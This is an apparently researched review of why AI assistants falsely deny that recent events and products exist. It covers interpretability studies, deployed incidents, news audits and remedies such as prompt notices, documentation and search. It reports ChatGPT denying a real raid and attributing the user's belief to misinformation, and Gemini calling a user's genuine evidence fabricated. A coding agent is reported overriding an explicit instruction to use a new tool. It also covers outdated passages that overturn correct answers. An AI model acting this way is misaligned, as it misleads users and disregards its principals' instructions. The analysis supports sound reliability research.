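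*Contrastive Projection* (2026) found no dedicated warning signal in Phi-2, a small Microsoft model. Asked for the heights of mountains, the model gave 3,724 metres for Mount Cook and about 2,800 metres for the fictional Mount Silverhorn, and it was almost equally uncertain about its next word in both cases. Inside the model, Mount Cook brought up words such as "volcano" and "climbers", while Silverhorn brought up only plausible numbers. On this account, an unfamiliar name simply fails to retrieve any facts. The paper cautions that its method can miss weak signals, so Phi-2 could still have a flag like the one in Gemma 2.

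### Judging a thing real

Harry Potter is a familiar name but not a real person, so recognising a name and judging it real must be different processes. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, measure the judgement by having a model complete a sentence such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is". *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* uses the same method and gives the formula:

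P(real) = P("real") / (P("real") + P("fictional"))

Nutter and colleagues average the result over several wordings and system prompts. They also train probes on unrelated true and false statements, then apply the probes to statements that something exists. The probes give a second P(real), which doesn't depend on the model's choice of words.

They found that training can disturb both measures. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on synthetic documents that other models had written to instil a particular behaviour, such as concern for animal welfare. The documents had nothing to do with Harry Potter or the Tyrell Corporation, the company in *Blade Runner*, yet the model became much more likely to call both real.

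| P(real) in Qwen3-14B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tyrell Corporation, by completion | 3% | 53% |
| Harry Potter, by completion | 1% | 55% |
| Real things, by probe | 76% | 60% |
| Made-up things, by probe | 45% | 50% |

The gap between real and made-up things shrank from 87 percentage points to 31 when measured by completions, and from 30 to about 10 when measured by probes. The probe gap shrank mainly because the scores for real things fell, so the probes suggest more false denials, whereas the completions suggest more false affirmations. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* supports the interpretation based on completions, since the completion score for real things stayed between 95% and 96% in every model it tested. The probe scores are also hard to take literally as probabilities, because they were 45% for made-up things even before the fine-tuning.

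P(real) can't yet explain why a model denies that the Halden 5 exists. Two of Nutter and colleagues' real examples are penicillin and Princess Diana, which appear thousands of times in any model's training text, while a post-cutoff phone doesn't appear at all. The completion also forces a choice between "real" and "fictional", so a model with no information still gets a score. A low score could reflect information suggesting that the phone is fictional, or only a tendency to label unfamiliar things fictional.

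### Two versions of the current year

A model could also deny that the Halden 5 exists because it assumes that the current date is when its training data ended. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* measures which year a model assumes it is without asking the model directly. The researchers gave models phrases such as "In 1960 there" and compared the probability of "was" or "were" with that of "is", "are" or "will". The first year for which the past tense is less likely is the year the model treats as current in its choice of tense.

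In 13 base models, which had only been through pretraining, the year from the grammar test was off from the training cutoff by about 10 months on average. The perplexity method from *Dated Data* was off by 2.7 years on the same models. A version of the grammar test that uses months as well as years was slightly closer, at about 9 months on average, although for one model it gave January 2029, which was five years too late.

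The year a model states when asked comes instead from its training as an assistant. Before that training, OLMo2-1B gave widely scattered years in response to ten prompts. Afterward, it answered 2023 every time. When the researchers added 200 to every year in the assistant training data, the model said it was 2223, but its verb tenses still implied 2022.

A date in the prompt also affects the year a model states more than the verb tenses it uses. The researchers trained a version of OLMo2-1B with the current year in its system prompt, then tested it with all 351 years from 1900 to 2250. The model stated the given year in 94.6% of cases, but its verb tenses matched that year in only 1.7%. Newer and larger models did better on tense, though not consistently. Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-9B both always stated the given year, but the 27B model's tenses matched it 53% of the time and the 9B model's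 1% of the time.

These figures overstate the problem for most users, because few people tell a model that it is 1900 or 2250. The year implied by the small OLMo model's tenses could move between 2019 and 2030, and it matched the prompt exactly when the prompt gave 2029. The test also works in whole years, so it can't show whether a model told that it is November 2026 still writes as if it were June.

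The two years seem to depend on different parts of the model. In OLMo2-7B, the researchers consistently found the information behind the tense at the year's last token, across layers 4 to 22, but the stated year depended on different tokens and layers when they reworded the question. Editing the smaller model's weights could shift either year while leaving the other almost unchanged.

A model can therefore correctly give the date as November 2026 while other parts of its processing still use an earlier date as the present. This would explain an answer that gives the right date and then names the Halden 4 as the newest phone. It would also fit the FinDendro results, in which a date in the prompt changed models' claims of knowledge far more than their accuracy. But verb tense is only one sign of an assumed date, and the researchers didn't test whether it predicts when a model will deny that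 a new product exists.

### Where stated confidence comes from

If the model adds that it is "95% sure", that number has a separate source. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) traces how Gemma 3 27B produces this number, mainly on trivia questions with short answers. The paper tests whether the model works out its confidence when the prompt asks for it or already while answering.

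The evidence suggests that the model forms its confidence just after it answers, before it begins to write that confidence down. Information about confidence appears first at the line break straight after the answer, in layers 21 to 25, and then at the position where the model writes its confidence, in layers 30 to 35. When the researchers copied the line-break activations from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, even though the question and answer were unchanged. Preventing the later position from drawing directly on the question and answer had almost no effect. Most of these results also held in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model.

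Stated confidence also reflected more than the probability of the answer's words. Token probabilities explained about 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and activations at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates how well its answer fits the question. That evaluation wasn't especially accurate, since stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71, slightly worse than the 0.75 from token probabilities alone.

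Other work suggests that models' internal activations contain better information about their errors than their stated confidence does. Gemma 3 4B's stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.55 on trivia, but a probe that Cacioli trained on a middle layer reached 0.84. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied three model families with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5-7B, a probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with how often the model answered a question correctly. The direction in the activations that predicted accuracy was almost at right angles to the one that predicted stated confidence (cosine below 0.04, where 0 is a right angle and 1 is the same direction).

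Miao and Ungar take this to mean that the model has the information but fails to express it. Steering supports part of their claim, because moving along the confidence direction raised Mistral 7B's average confidence on mathematics problems from 23% to 99%. The right angle is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost any two directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles, and two signals can rise and fall together even if probes read them along different directions.

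They also found that the two directions pointed opposite ways when a model had to solve a problem and rate its confidence in the same reply. This result is hard to reconcile with the finding that confidence stated after reasoning is usually better calibrated, and it may be specific to small models or to the prompts used in the study.

Reading the model's internal signals more accurately would help with the Halden 5 only if the weights held some sign that the model was wrong to deny the phone exists. With trivia they often do, because the model has read about the subject and may have partly learned the answer. With a phone released after the cutoff, the activations could reveal at most that the name is unfamiliar or that the question concerns a recent date. Either would be a good reason to abstain but would not show whether the phone exists.

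### Tracing a denial

A probe that seems to detect wrong answers about recent things may only be detecting the date. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) points out that if a test combines easy pre-cutoff questions with post-cutoff ones, nearly all the right answers fall before the cutoff, so a probe can score well by detecting that a question mentions 2025. To address this, the paper adds obscure pre-cutoff questions that the model gets wrong and checks whether the probe still works on pre-cutoff questions alone. It also compares each probe with a classifier that uses only features of the question, such as its year, length and keywords. Only the probe's advantage over that classifier is evidence that it detects something inside the model.

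Researchers could use the same controls to study false denials. They could give a model matched real and invented post-cutoff names and look for activations that differ between denials and abstentions. They could then use steering to test whether changing the familiarity signal, P(real) or the assumed date turns an abstention into a denial. Researchers have not yet run this experiment, and the 283 song titles are the closest they have come to testing real post-cutoff names. Outsiders could run it on open models, but they can't inspect the activations of the closed commercial models that most customers use. Anthropic can inspect its own models, but it reported in 2025 that tracing a prompt of a few dozen words took researchers several hours.

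## Reported cases from deployed systems

Journalists and users have published cases of commercial AI products denying real events or ignoring real tools. In several cases, the system could have looked up the answer.

### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026, US forces raided Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later Brian Barrett, executive editor of *Wired*, asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," and the AI search service Perplexity also denied the raid. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, notes that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), a Tow Center for Digital Journalism analysis, gives September 2024 as the training cutoff of the ChatGPT version Barrett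 used.

Both ChatGPT and Perplexity also explained why Barrett might believe in the raid. ChatGPT suggested sensational headlines and misinformation on social media, and Perplexity suggested misinformation or "hypothetical scenarios". Neither had any evidence about what he had read. Someone who asks a chatbot to check a surprising story is already unsure of it, so an explanation like this could talk them out of a true belief. But the denial was almost no evidence against the raid, because without a search ChatGPT would presumably have given the same answer on 2 January, before the raid happened.

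*Wired* called the answers "expected behavior" because the models' training data ended before the raid. The Tow Center disagrees. When it gave ChatGPT the same prompt on 5 January, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center attributes the earlier error to inconsistent decisions about when to search, which it calls "a product defect" in a service that advertises web search. A Perplexity spokesperson told *Wired* that the company's system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". Columbia Journalism Review takes this to mean that the system used less computation on the question and may have relied on old data.

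ChatGPT got the news right when Marcus tried it a couple of hours after reading about Barrett's test. He supposes that OpenAI had already patched that particular problem by hand, but he offers no evidence, and a search tool that runs only some of the time would produce the same change in answers. But the Tow Center's single repeat can't rule out a patch.

Everyone in this dispute accepts that the model's weights contained nothing about the raid, and they differ mainly over how much to blame the missing search. But the missing search doesn't explain why ChatGPT replied with a denial when it could have said that its data ended in September 2024 and that it hadn't checked the news. Perplexity's answer falsely stated, without giving a date, that there had been no invasion. Columbia Journalism Review grants that the answer was "technically accurate", since it described Maduro as president "as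 of late 2025", but that is too generous because the date applies only to his being president.

### Present events taken for fiction

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 the day before its release on 18 November 2025 and told it that the year was 2025. The model "refused to believe me", he wrote in a post on X quoted in The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*. It insisted that the year was 2024 and accused him of trying to mislead it. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) reports that the model's search tool was off and that it called his evidence fabricated. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model accepted the date and apologised once it had access to current information.

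ChatGPT had denied the raid without seeing any reports of it, whereas Gemini 3 rejected evidence in its prompt. Rejecting it makes sense if the year is 2024, because an article from 2025 would then have to be fake. A model might start from that assumption if its weights encode the end of its training data as the present, as the verb-tense tests suggest some models' weights do. The assumption is still a bad one, because people always use a model after its cutoff. Gemini 3 Pro's cutoff is January 2025, so at release the model should have treated 2025 as far more likely than 2024.

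Turning search on doesn't always remove the doubt. Gemini 3 Pro's visible reasoning has described genuine search results from 2026 as satire, a simulation or a test. Sometimes the final answer was still correct, so a user who read only the answer would not notice the doubt.

In a case from spring 2026, a model's doubt about a recent event did appear in its answer. In *Adventures With AI*, an article in *The Nation*, Wiener (2026) describes asking Gemini who had said a sentence he had saved about protests in Minnesota. Gemini attributed it to Bruce Springsteen at a "No Kings" rally in St. Paul, then to Bernie Sanders, Naomi Klein and the organiser Ezra Levin, and withdrew each name when Wiener challenged it. Finally, it said that the rally had never taken place and that it had based its reply on a "future" scenario. Some 200,000 people had attended the rally on 28 March, and Wiener had watched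 the livestream.

Missing information can't fully explain this denial, because Gemini had described the rally correctly a few messages earlier. Wiener had questioned only whether the quotation came from the rally, not whether the rally took place. After several corrections in a row, Gemini withdrew a true statement along with the false ones.

Wiener put the same question to the free versions of Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude. Copilot replied that "no verifiable source exists" and that there was no record of the sentence anywhere. Claude wrote that it could not find the quotation and suggested that it might come from social media, a speech or a newsletter. Wiener had copied the sentence from somewhere, so Copilot's claim was almost certainly false. Claude reported only that its own search had failed, and nothing in Wiener's account contradicts that.

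### A tool the agent would not use

A false denial can also take the form of an action. Microsoft's *Why AI coding agents keep using deprecated CLIs and SDKs* (2026) describes a test of a coding agent, a model that writes and runs code for a developer. A Microsoft team was about to replace the Yeoman generator, an old program for setting up SharePoint projects, with a new command-line tool, and wanted to know before the full launch whether agents would use the new tool.

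The agent used the old generator. When the testers explicitly told it to use the new tool, it treated the instruction as imprecise and used the old generator anyway. In one evaluation, by Microsoft's paraphrase, the model's reasoning included the possibility that a standalone tool had come out. One had, but the model settled on the standard approach without checking.

Microsoft attributes this to the balance of the training text, which may include ten years of tutorials and forum answers about an established tool but only a few announcements about a new one. The name made the problem worse, because "SPFx CLI" just means "the command-line tool for the SharePoint Framework" and could also describe the old program. A model is less likely to mistake a distinctive name such as "Vite" for another way of referring to an older tool. The risk with "Halden 5" is in between, because the number marks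 it as new but a model could read it as a mistake for "Halden 4".

Microsoft's article calls the agent's choice rational given its data. That is fair when the developer names no tool, but harder to defend when the developer asks for the new one, because the request is evidence that the tool exists and the agent could have checked by running a single command. The article doesn't name the model or give the number of runs, so it can't support a failure rate. Microsoft also has a stake in the problem, because it builds add-ons to correct it.

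This kind of error is easy to miss. A developer who gets a working project may never notice that the agent built it with a tool Microsoft is retiring, whereas the Halden customer can read the claim and dispute it.

### A suspected model swap

In May 2026 a customer posted *Stealth Model Swap?* (2026) on OpenAI's developer forum. The customer had selected GPT-5.5 High and asked for its training cutoff. The answer was June 2024 in the web version of ChatGPT on a Plus account and in the coding product Codex on a business account, but August 2025 in the web version on the business account. OpenAI's documentation lists the cutoff as 1 December 2025. The customer had also noticed worse code over the previous 48 hours, and concluded that OpenAI was secretly sending requests to an older model.

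Other users objected that models are bad at describing themselves, so the customer tried again. When told not to search, the model in Codex gave GPT-4o, from May 2024, as the latest OpenAI model it could name. It also described itself as "Codex based on GPT-5.0". Another user asked GPT-5.5, without search, for the latest news of the war in Ukraine, and its answer covered events only up to late June 2024. The customer argued that so many matching answers could hardly be a coincidence.

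The answers could agree because they share a cause. If training or a system prompt had indicated to GPT-5.5 that its data end in June 2024, it would report that date and might also pick a "latest" model and "latest" news to fit. A single line about the cutoff changed GPT-4o's answers to users about Biden's meeting with Xi. GPT-5.5's answer about GPT-4o began by restating the June 2024 date, so it was not a separate measurement.

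The reported date is good evidence of a swap only if an older model is much more likely to give it than the real GPT-5.5. The OpenAI employee who replied in *Stealth Model Swap?* wrote that GPT-5.5 "may still report" June 2024, which suggests the real model gives that date fairly often. GPT-5, the model the customer suspected, doesn't fit the date especially well. Its stated cutoff is September 2024, and it reported October 2024 when the FinDendro researchers asked. Self-reported dates also change for reasons unrelated to knowledge, as they did between two Mistral models with identical measured cutoffs.

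*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), a study of how customers might detect model substitution, found a similar weakness in questions about a model's identity. Models could usually name their family and developer, but they answered questions about their size or numerical precision correctly less than 5% of the time and often invented values. The study concludes that such questions can't distinguish models within one family, which is what the GPT-5.5 customer was trying to do. A provider can also override what a model says about itself with one line in the system prompt.

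OpenAI may still have swapped the model. The employee listed routing to another model, an out-of-date self-report and a documentation error as possible explanations, and promised an update. Outside tests can't easily determine whether a swap occurred, because methods that use only a model's output often give "limited robustness" against realistic substitution, according to *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026).

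The customer could have learned more by asking about specific events from early 2025 with search off. Jia's tests put the end of GPT-5.5's knowledge at June 2025, so correct answers about unpredictable events from those months would have been strong evidence that the model's data did not end in 2024. Wrong answers or refusals would have been less informative, since a model may not output everything it learned in training.

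### Audits of assistants on news

Audits put the same questions to several assistants and count the errors. The largest one on news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The assistants gave these answers in late May and early June 2025 to 30 questions from real audiences.

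The journalists found significant accuracy problems in 20% of the answers. The report lists outdated information among the most common problems but gives no separate rate for it. The EBU (2025) press release says the 20% includes both outdated information and invented details, so the figure is better read as a rough upper limit on the share of seriously outdated answers. DW, the German broadcaster, found accuracy problems in 29% of the answers to its own questions. One answer named Olaf Scholz as chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz took over.

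Some assistants gave outdated answers even when the correct information was available. In late May, ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot each named Francis when asked who the Pope was, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot's answer also included the date of his death. Gemini described Donald Trump's re-election as a future possibility while citing a White House page that contained the correct information.

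In the same audit, the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked Gemini, "Why were NASA astronauts stuck in space?" Gemini replied that astronauts "have not been stuck in space" and that the user might be thinking of a science-fiction film. It gave the Portuguese broadcaster RTP a similar answer. In fact, two astronauts had spent more than nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days. Their stay began in June 2024. Gemini's free version ran 2.5 Flash, and according to LLMLagBench, that model's knowledge of the news drops in the same month.

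Across all four assistants, however, 16% of answers to this question had significant problems other than sourcing, one of the lowest rates for any question. Anyone who saw only the two Gemini replies would probably guess a much higher rate.

The assistants declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), compared with 3% in the BBC's earlier study. The EBU and BBC also cite the ratings company NewsGuard, which found that chatbots' non-response rate fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero a year later, as they adopted web search.

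A later audit, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026), includes a rate for one kind of outdated answer. The researchers used a model to help write 2,100 multiple-choice questions from BBC stories over two weeks in February 2026, and put them to six chatbots within about a day of publication. With search on, the chatbots got 88% right. Three models, including Gemini 3 Pro, itself one of the six chatbots tested, sorted the 1,497 errors by cause and attributed 27 to confused or outdated timing, or 1.8% of the errors and about one answer in 470. The researchers think this is an undercount because many timing mistakes also fit a larger category, answers based on the wrong source.

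Search raised accuracy on the US and Canadian questions from 51–61% to 89–97%, when guessing would have scored 20%. Another 123 errors came from models overriding retrieved evidence with their own beliefs. By the paper's percentages, Gemini 3 Pro did this in about 28 of its 2,100 answers, compared with roughly ten at most for each of the two higher-scoring chatbots. Not all of those beliefs concerned dates, but the pattern fits Karpathy's experience.

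The audit could not have detected an answer like "That didn't happen", because each question presented the event as fact and asked the chatbot to choose a detail, such as a figure or a place, from five options. If the chatbot didn't choose one, the testers' software asked again up to three times and then marked the answer wrong. The prompt also gave the day's date. On a single day in April, the researchers let the chatbots answer without options, and accuracy fell from 87% to about 70%.

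Suzgun and colleagues did test the opposite error. They altered a detail in each of 100 questions to make the premise false, and added "Insufficient information to answer" as the correct option.

| Chatbot | Flagged the false premise | Chose the right option |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | about 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

On this test Gemini 3 Pro was the best at rejecting false premises, and it belongs to the model family that told Karpathy his evidence was fake. As in the tests with invented names, a high score may come partly from disputing premises whether or not they are true. To rule this out, the researchers would also have had to count how often each chatbot disputed a true premise.

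### From cases to rates

The published cases show that deployed systems can falsely deny that new things exist, and that they sometimes blame the user or reject good evidence. These cases don't show how often this happens, because nobody recorded the conversations in which the same systems answered correctly. Even a very low error rate could produce more than enough false denials for journalists to report. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by October 2025. If each of them asked one question a week about something new, and ChatGPT falsely denied that it existed one time in a million, there would be 800 false denials a week.

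People also don't report errors at random. Karpathy's exchange spread because it was funny, and Barrett chose an event so extraordinary that a model might well have doubted it even after reading reports of it. A phone launch is less surprising, so the error rate for phones could be quite different. Companies also fix the examples that attract attention, so a famous prompt soon becomes a poor test.

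Other effects keep errors from being reported. Barrett, Karpathy and Wiener recognised false denials because they already knew the truth when they asked. A customer who is told that there is no Halden 5, and believes it, doesn't know there is an error to report.

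## Supplying the missing facts

Developers can prevent many false denials by putting the missing facts, or a warning about them, into the prompt. They can state the date, add notices about particular facts, supply documentation, or let the model search the web. None of these methods changes the model's weights. They differ mainly in who has to notice that the model lacks the information before a customer asks about the Halden 5.

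| Remedy | What it adds to the prompt | Who must anticipate the gap | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Today's date, sometimes with the model's cutoff | Nobody | Small effects in controlled tests |
| Notice | A few recent facts | The developer | Published wording, little measurement |
| Documentation | A description of a product or tool | The developer or user | Large gains in coding tests |
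| Search | Whatever pages the search returns | Usually the model | Large gains on news questions, few tests of the decision to search |

### Stating the date

Given today's date, a model can infer that it is now November, that its training text stopped in June, and that it is missing five months of phone launches, but it can't infer which phones were launched. In the tests described earlier, a date in the prompt had a much larger effect on the year a model stated and on its claims to know things than on its verb tenses or accuracy.

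Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, tested a related inference using 50 official recommendations with clear expiry dates. Four models saw each recommendation twice, once with a date on which it still applied and once with a later date, and chose between the old answer and its replacement. Changing the date alone had only a small effect. When the prompt also gave the expiry date, Qwen2.5-72B switched answers correctly in all 50 cases and Llama 3.1 70B in 47 or 50, depending on the format. The comparison is slightly unfair, because without the expiry date in the prompt, a model that had never learned of the replacement could not have worked out when the recommendation expired.

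Programmers face a similar problem, because a function may exist in one version of a software library and not in another. In *LibEvoBench*, Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models code from public projects with one function call missing. Adding the library's version number to the prompt didn't improve accuracy. The models changed some answers in response, but they lacked the version-specific knowledge to make the changes useful. Similarly, telling a model the date can at best get it to say it doesn't know whether the Halden 5 exists, instead of denying that it does.

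### Notices about particular facts

Anthropic publishes the main system prompts for its Claude apps, so outsiders can see how the company has worded its notices. According to Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026), these prompts don't apply to the API, the service through which other companies build on Claude. A shop's chatbot that runs on the same model therefore has no such notice unless the shop writes one.

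In July 2024, the prompt for Claude Opus 3 gave a cutoff of August 2023 and included an instruction to answer as a well-informed person from that month would. It had no rule about claims that the model couldn't check. That summer France called snap elections, and a model trained only through April 2024 couldn't give the new dates. Anthropic responded with clearer wording about the cutoff, which it says helped users understand the model's limits. Its example compares a reply from Claude Opus before the change with one from the newer Claude Sonnet 3.5 afterward, so the model changed along with the prompt.

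By November 2024, the Sonnet 3.5 prompt told Claude never to imply that possible post-cutoff events were "unverified or rumors", or inaccurate. That rules out the kind of explanation ChatGPT gave for the reports of Maduro's capture. The January 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.5 made the rule more general, telling it to avoid "agreeing with or denying" claims about later events. By April, the Opus 4.7 prompt also required Claude to say when an answer might be outdated and to direct the user to web search. Anthropic's September prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 adds that Claude should say it doesn't know a name or figure if it has no real basis for one.

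The wording about Anthropic's own products changed more sharply. The November 2025 prompt in Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026) listed the company's products, followed by the sentence "There are no other Anthropic products." That sentence instructed the model to make the closed-world assumption. Eight weeks later, Anthropic replaced it with a statement that Claude doesn't know other details, because the products may have changed since the prompt was last edited. The same edit added a new product, Cowork, to the list. By then the November sentence was false, and a model that followed it would have denied that Cowork existed, regardless of what its weights contained.

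Lists of current models go out of date just as quickly. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic's newest models were Fable 5.1, Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. By 9 November, all four lines had a newer model. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) shows that the company updated the list in that model's prompt on 30 October and again on 9 November. Anthropic also warns in the prompt that "Claude's product knowledge ends here" and that details may have changed.

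The notice about the suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was still in the November version of the prompt, almost five months after the event. Without it, Claude Opus 5 would have followed the prompt's general rule and neither confirmed nor denied the suspension. The notice includes the dates and a link, so Claude can confirm the suspension. In it, Anthropic also tells Claude to look for newer information when it can search, because the situation may have changed.

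The September prompt for Fable 5.1 has no such notice. The model's training cutoff is the end of June, so its training text could include the suspension on 12 June but not the restoration of access on 1 July. Without search, it might describe the suspension as still in force.

It is hard to tell how well any of this works. Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, suggests that a system prompt can often be read as a list of things the model used to do wrong. If so, two years of instructions against denial mean the habit was probably persistent, though developers also copy old instructions from one prompt to the next. A proper test would ask the same model the same questions with and without the notice. Outsiders would also need the rest of the prompt to run it. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, reports that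 Fable 5.1 described further blocks of instructions that Anthropic doesn't publish, including guidance on web search.

A notice also helps only with questions the developer foresaw. Anthropic has a reason to write one about its own models but won't write one about the Halden 5.

### Supplying documentation

Documentation covers a whole subject, so nobody has to predict the exact question. *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills* (Schmid and McDonald, 2026) tested this approach at Google with 117 requests for code that uses its Gemini models. Programmers call these models through a software development kit (SDK), and Google has replaced its older SDKs. A request counted as a failure if the model wrote code that used an old SDK.

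Without help, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview passed 28% of the requests, and the two Gemini 3.0 models passed 6.8%. Schmid and McDonald then gave the models a "skill", a short file that describes the current models and SDKs, shows sample code and lists the official documentation pages. With the skill, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview passed at least 95% of the requests in every category.

Besides the file, the models received a new system instruction, a tool for opening the skill and another for downloading the documentation, so it's unclear from this test how much of the gain came from the file alone. Code could also pass without working, as long as it avoided the old SDKs.

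The older Gemini 2.5 models gained much less. Schmid and McDonald attribute this to weaker reasoning, which is plausible because a model has to recognise that the skill applies, open it and follow it rather than its training. They don't report which of these steps failed. They also warn that users have to update the skill themselves, and that an old copy could eventually do "more harm than good".

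In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) set a harder test that required the code to run. They collected 270 changes made to eight Python libraries after December 2023 and asked 11 older models, including GPT-4o mini and several versions of CodeLlama, to write code using each change. Prompts without documentation still included a short description of the change. The researchers first checked whether the code contained any attempt to use the change, then ran the code that did.

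| | Description only | With full documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Code attempts to use the change | 74.64% | 92.87% |
| Of that code, share that runs | 42.55% | 66.36% |
| Share of all attempts that pass both checks | about 34% | about 58% |

The last row comes from adding up the paper's counts for each model. Documentation helped a lot on average, but it didn't always help. On changes to existing functions, the share of code that ran fell when the researchers added documentation, from 42% to 14% for CodeLlama 13B and from 78% to 70% for GPT-4o mini.

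Some failures came from ignoring the documentation. When the researchers asked GPT-4o mini to use a new function called `unique_values`, the model called the older function `unique` and used the new name as a label for the result. This is similar to a model assuming that "Halden 5" is a mistake for "Halden 4". Even with documentation, step-by-step reasoning and an instruction to check the code, 976 of 2,970 attempts failed, but the model ignored the change entirely in only 82 of those (8%). Far more often, it tried to use the change and got a detail wrong, or made an unrelated programming error.

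The two tests therefore don't conflict. Choosing the current SDK is close to accepting that the Halden 5 exists, while writing code that runs is more like describing every feature of the phone correctly. The tests also used models separated by about two years of progress.

Documentation also raised scores by 10 to 20 percentage points in *LibEvoBench*, but Cipollone and colleagues had removed the function's name from it. The model still had to recall the name from its weights, so the gain shows the benefit of a clearer request more than the benefit of supplying a missing fact.

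### Deciding to search

Web search can supply facts that no developer anticipated. But if the model decides when to search, something in the question has to prompt it to do so. A customer who asks whether the Halden 5 has a headphone socket gives no hint that the phone is new, and a model that treats the name as an error may answer without searching.

Cipollone and colleagues describe the same problem in programming. Coding agents look up documentation when they detect a gap in their knowledge, but a model that has missed a change can write outdated code that still runs. No error appears, which "gives retrieval nothing to act on".

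*Look It Up* (2025) noted that there was no standard way to measure how well closed commercial models decide when to search. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) offers one. It tests five commercial models, with and without their built-in search, on two sets of questions. One set is within the models' knowledge, and the other is drawn from news of 17 and 18 November 2025, which the researchers believe came after the models' cutoffs. On the news questions, a model should search if it can and abstain if it can't. On the questions within its knowledge, it gains credit for correct answers given without a search and loses credit for needless searches and abstentions, so a model that always searches would do badly on them.

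The paper concludes that part of what looks like self-knowledge is sensitivity to wording. A question with a word such as "latest" might trigger a search when one about equally recent events, but without that word, doesn't. Testers therefore need several wordings of each question. To check whether questions about the US midterm elections triggered a search, Anthropic used more than 200 prompts, with three wordings of each question, according to its *election safeguards update*.

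Whether the model searches greatly affects how strongly a denial indicates that a phone doesn't exist. Suppose that a search always finds a phone if it is real, and that after searching, the model denies the existence of 95% of invented phones. When it doesn't search, it denies the existence of 80% of real post-cutoff phones and 85% of invented ones, as in the original example.

| How often the model searches | Likelihood ratio of a denial | Chance of no such phone, if it was 10% before |
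|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.06 | 11% |
| Half the time | 2.25 | 20% |
| 90% of the time | about 12 | 57% |

These figures apply to a customer who can't see whether the model ran a search. If the customer can see that it didn't, the ratio returns to 1.06, however often the model usually searches.

Developers can make a model's decision to search depend less on its own doubt. Anthropic's April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, for example, requires Claude to look for a suitable tool before saying that it lacks access to something. Developers could write a similar rule requiring a model to search before it denies that a product exists. Users can get much the same effect by telling the model to search.

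### When memory and the page disagree

A model may contradict a page even when it is in the prompt, as Gemini 3 Pro sometimes did in the news audit by Suzgun and colleagues. The opposite error of relying on an out-of-date page may be more common.

Ahmed and colleagues collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy in which official guidance had changed. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly from memory, then added a short passage stating the old guidance. The passage overturned 30% of the correct answers from a Llama model and 37% from a Qwen model. Adding an instruction to follow the passage raised those rates to 66% and 75%.

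Developers might well write that instruction to stop a model from denying new facts. It works, since the models followed up-to-date passages in 97% to 100% of trials. But they also followed many outdated ones, so with this instruction the answer depends heavily on which page the search returns. Better models don't necessarily avoid the problem, because a single outdated document overturned 74 of GPT-5.5's 83 correct medical answers. Models were misled less often on software questions, at rates of 17% to 35% across four open models.

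These passages were much simpler than real web pages. Each gave a recommendation in a single line under a heading with a year, and one version of the heading wrongly called the document the "most current". A full page might contain other signs of its age. Still, the same error could affect the Halden customer. If a search in November returns a shop page from June that lists the Halden 4 as the newest model, the assistant can deny that the Halden 5 exists and cite that page as its source.

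In tests with two models, putting newer documents first modestly reduced the rate of overturned answers, by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate. Without dates the benefit was small, and wrong dates could put the outdated page first. Pages that state when their information expires would help more, but shops rarely include this when they call a phone their newest.

An unsuccessful search can also do harm. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes models that recalled a correct answer but abandoned it because the search returned nothing useful. If a phone is said to be on general sale, an empty result is some evidence that it doesn't exist, but for an obscure historical fact it may show only that the search was poor.

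It isn't always possible to tell whether the page or the model caused an error. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) tries to separate the two by running models with different search tools and examining what each tool returned. Gemini's built-in search doesn't show its results, so the researchers had to work around it.

### A source the reader can check

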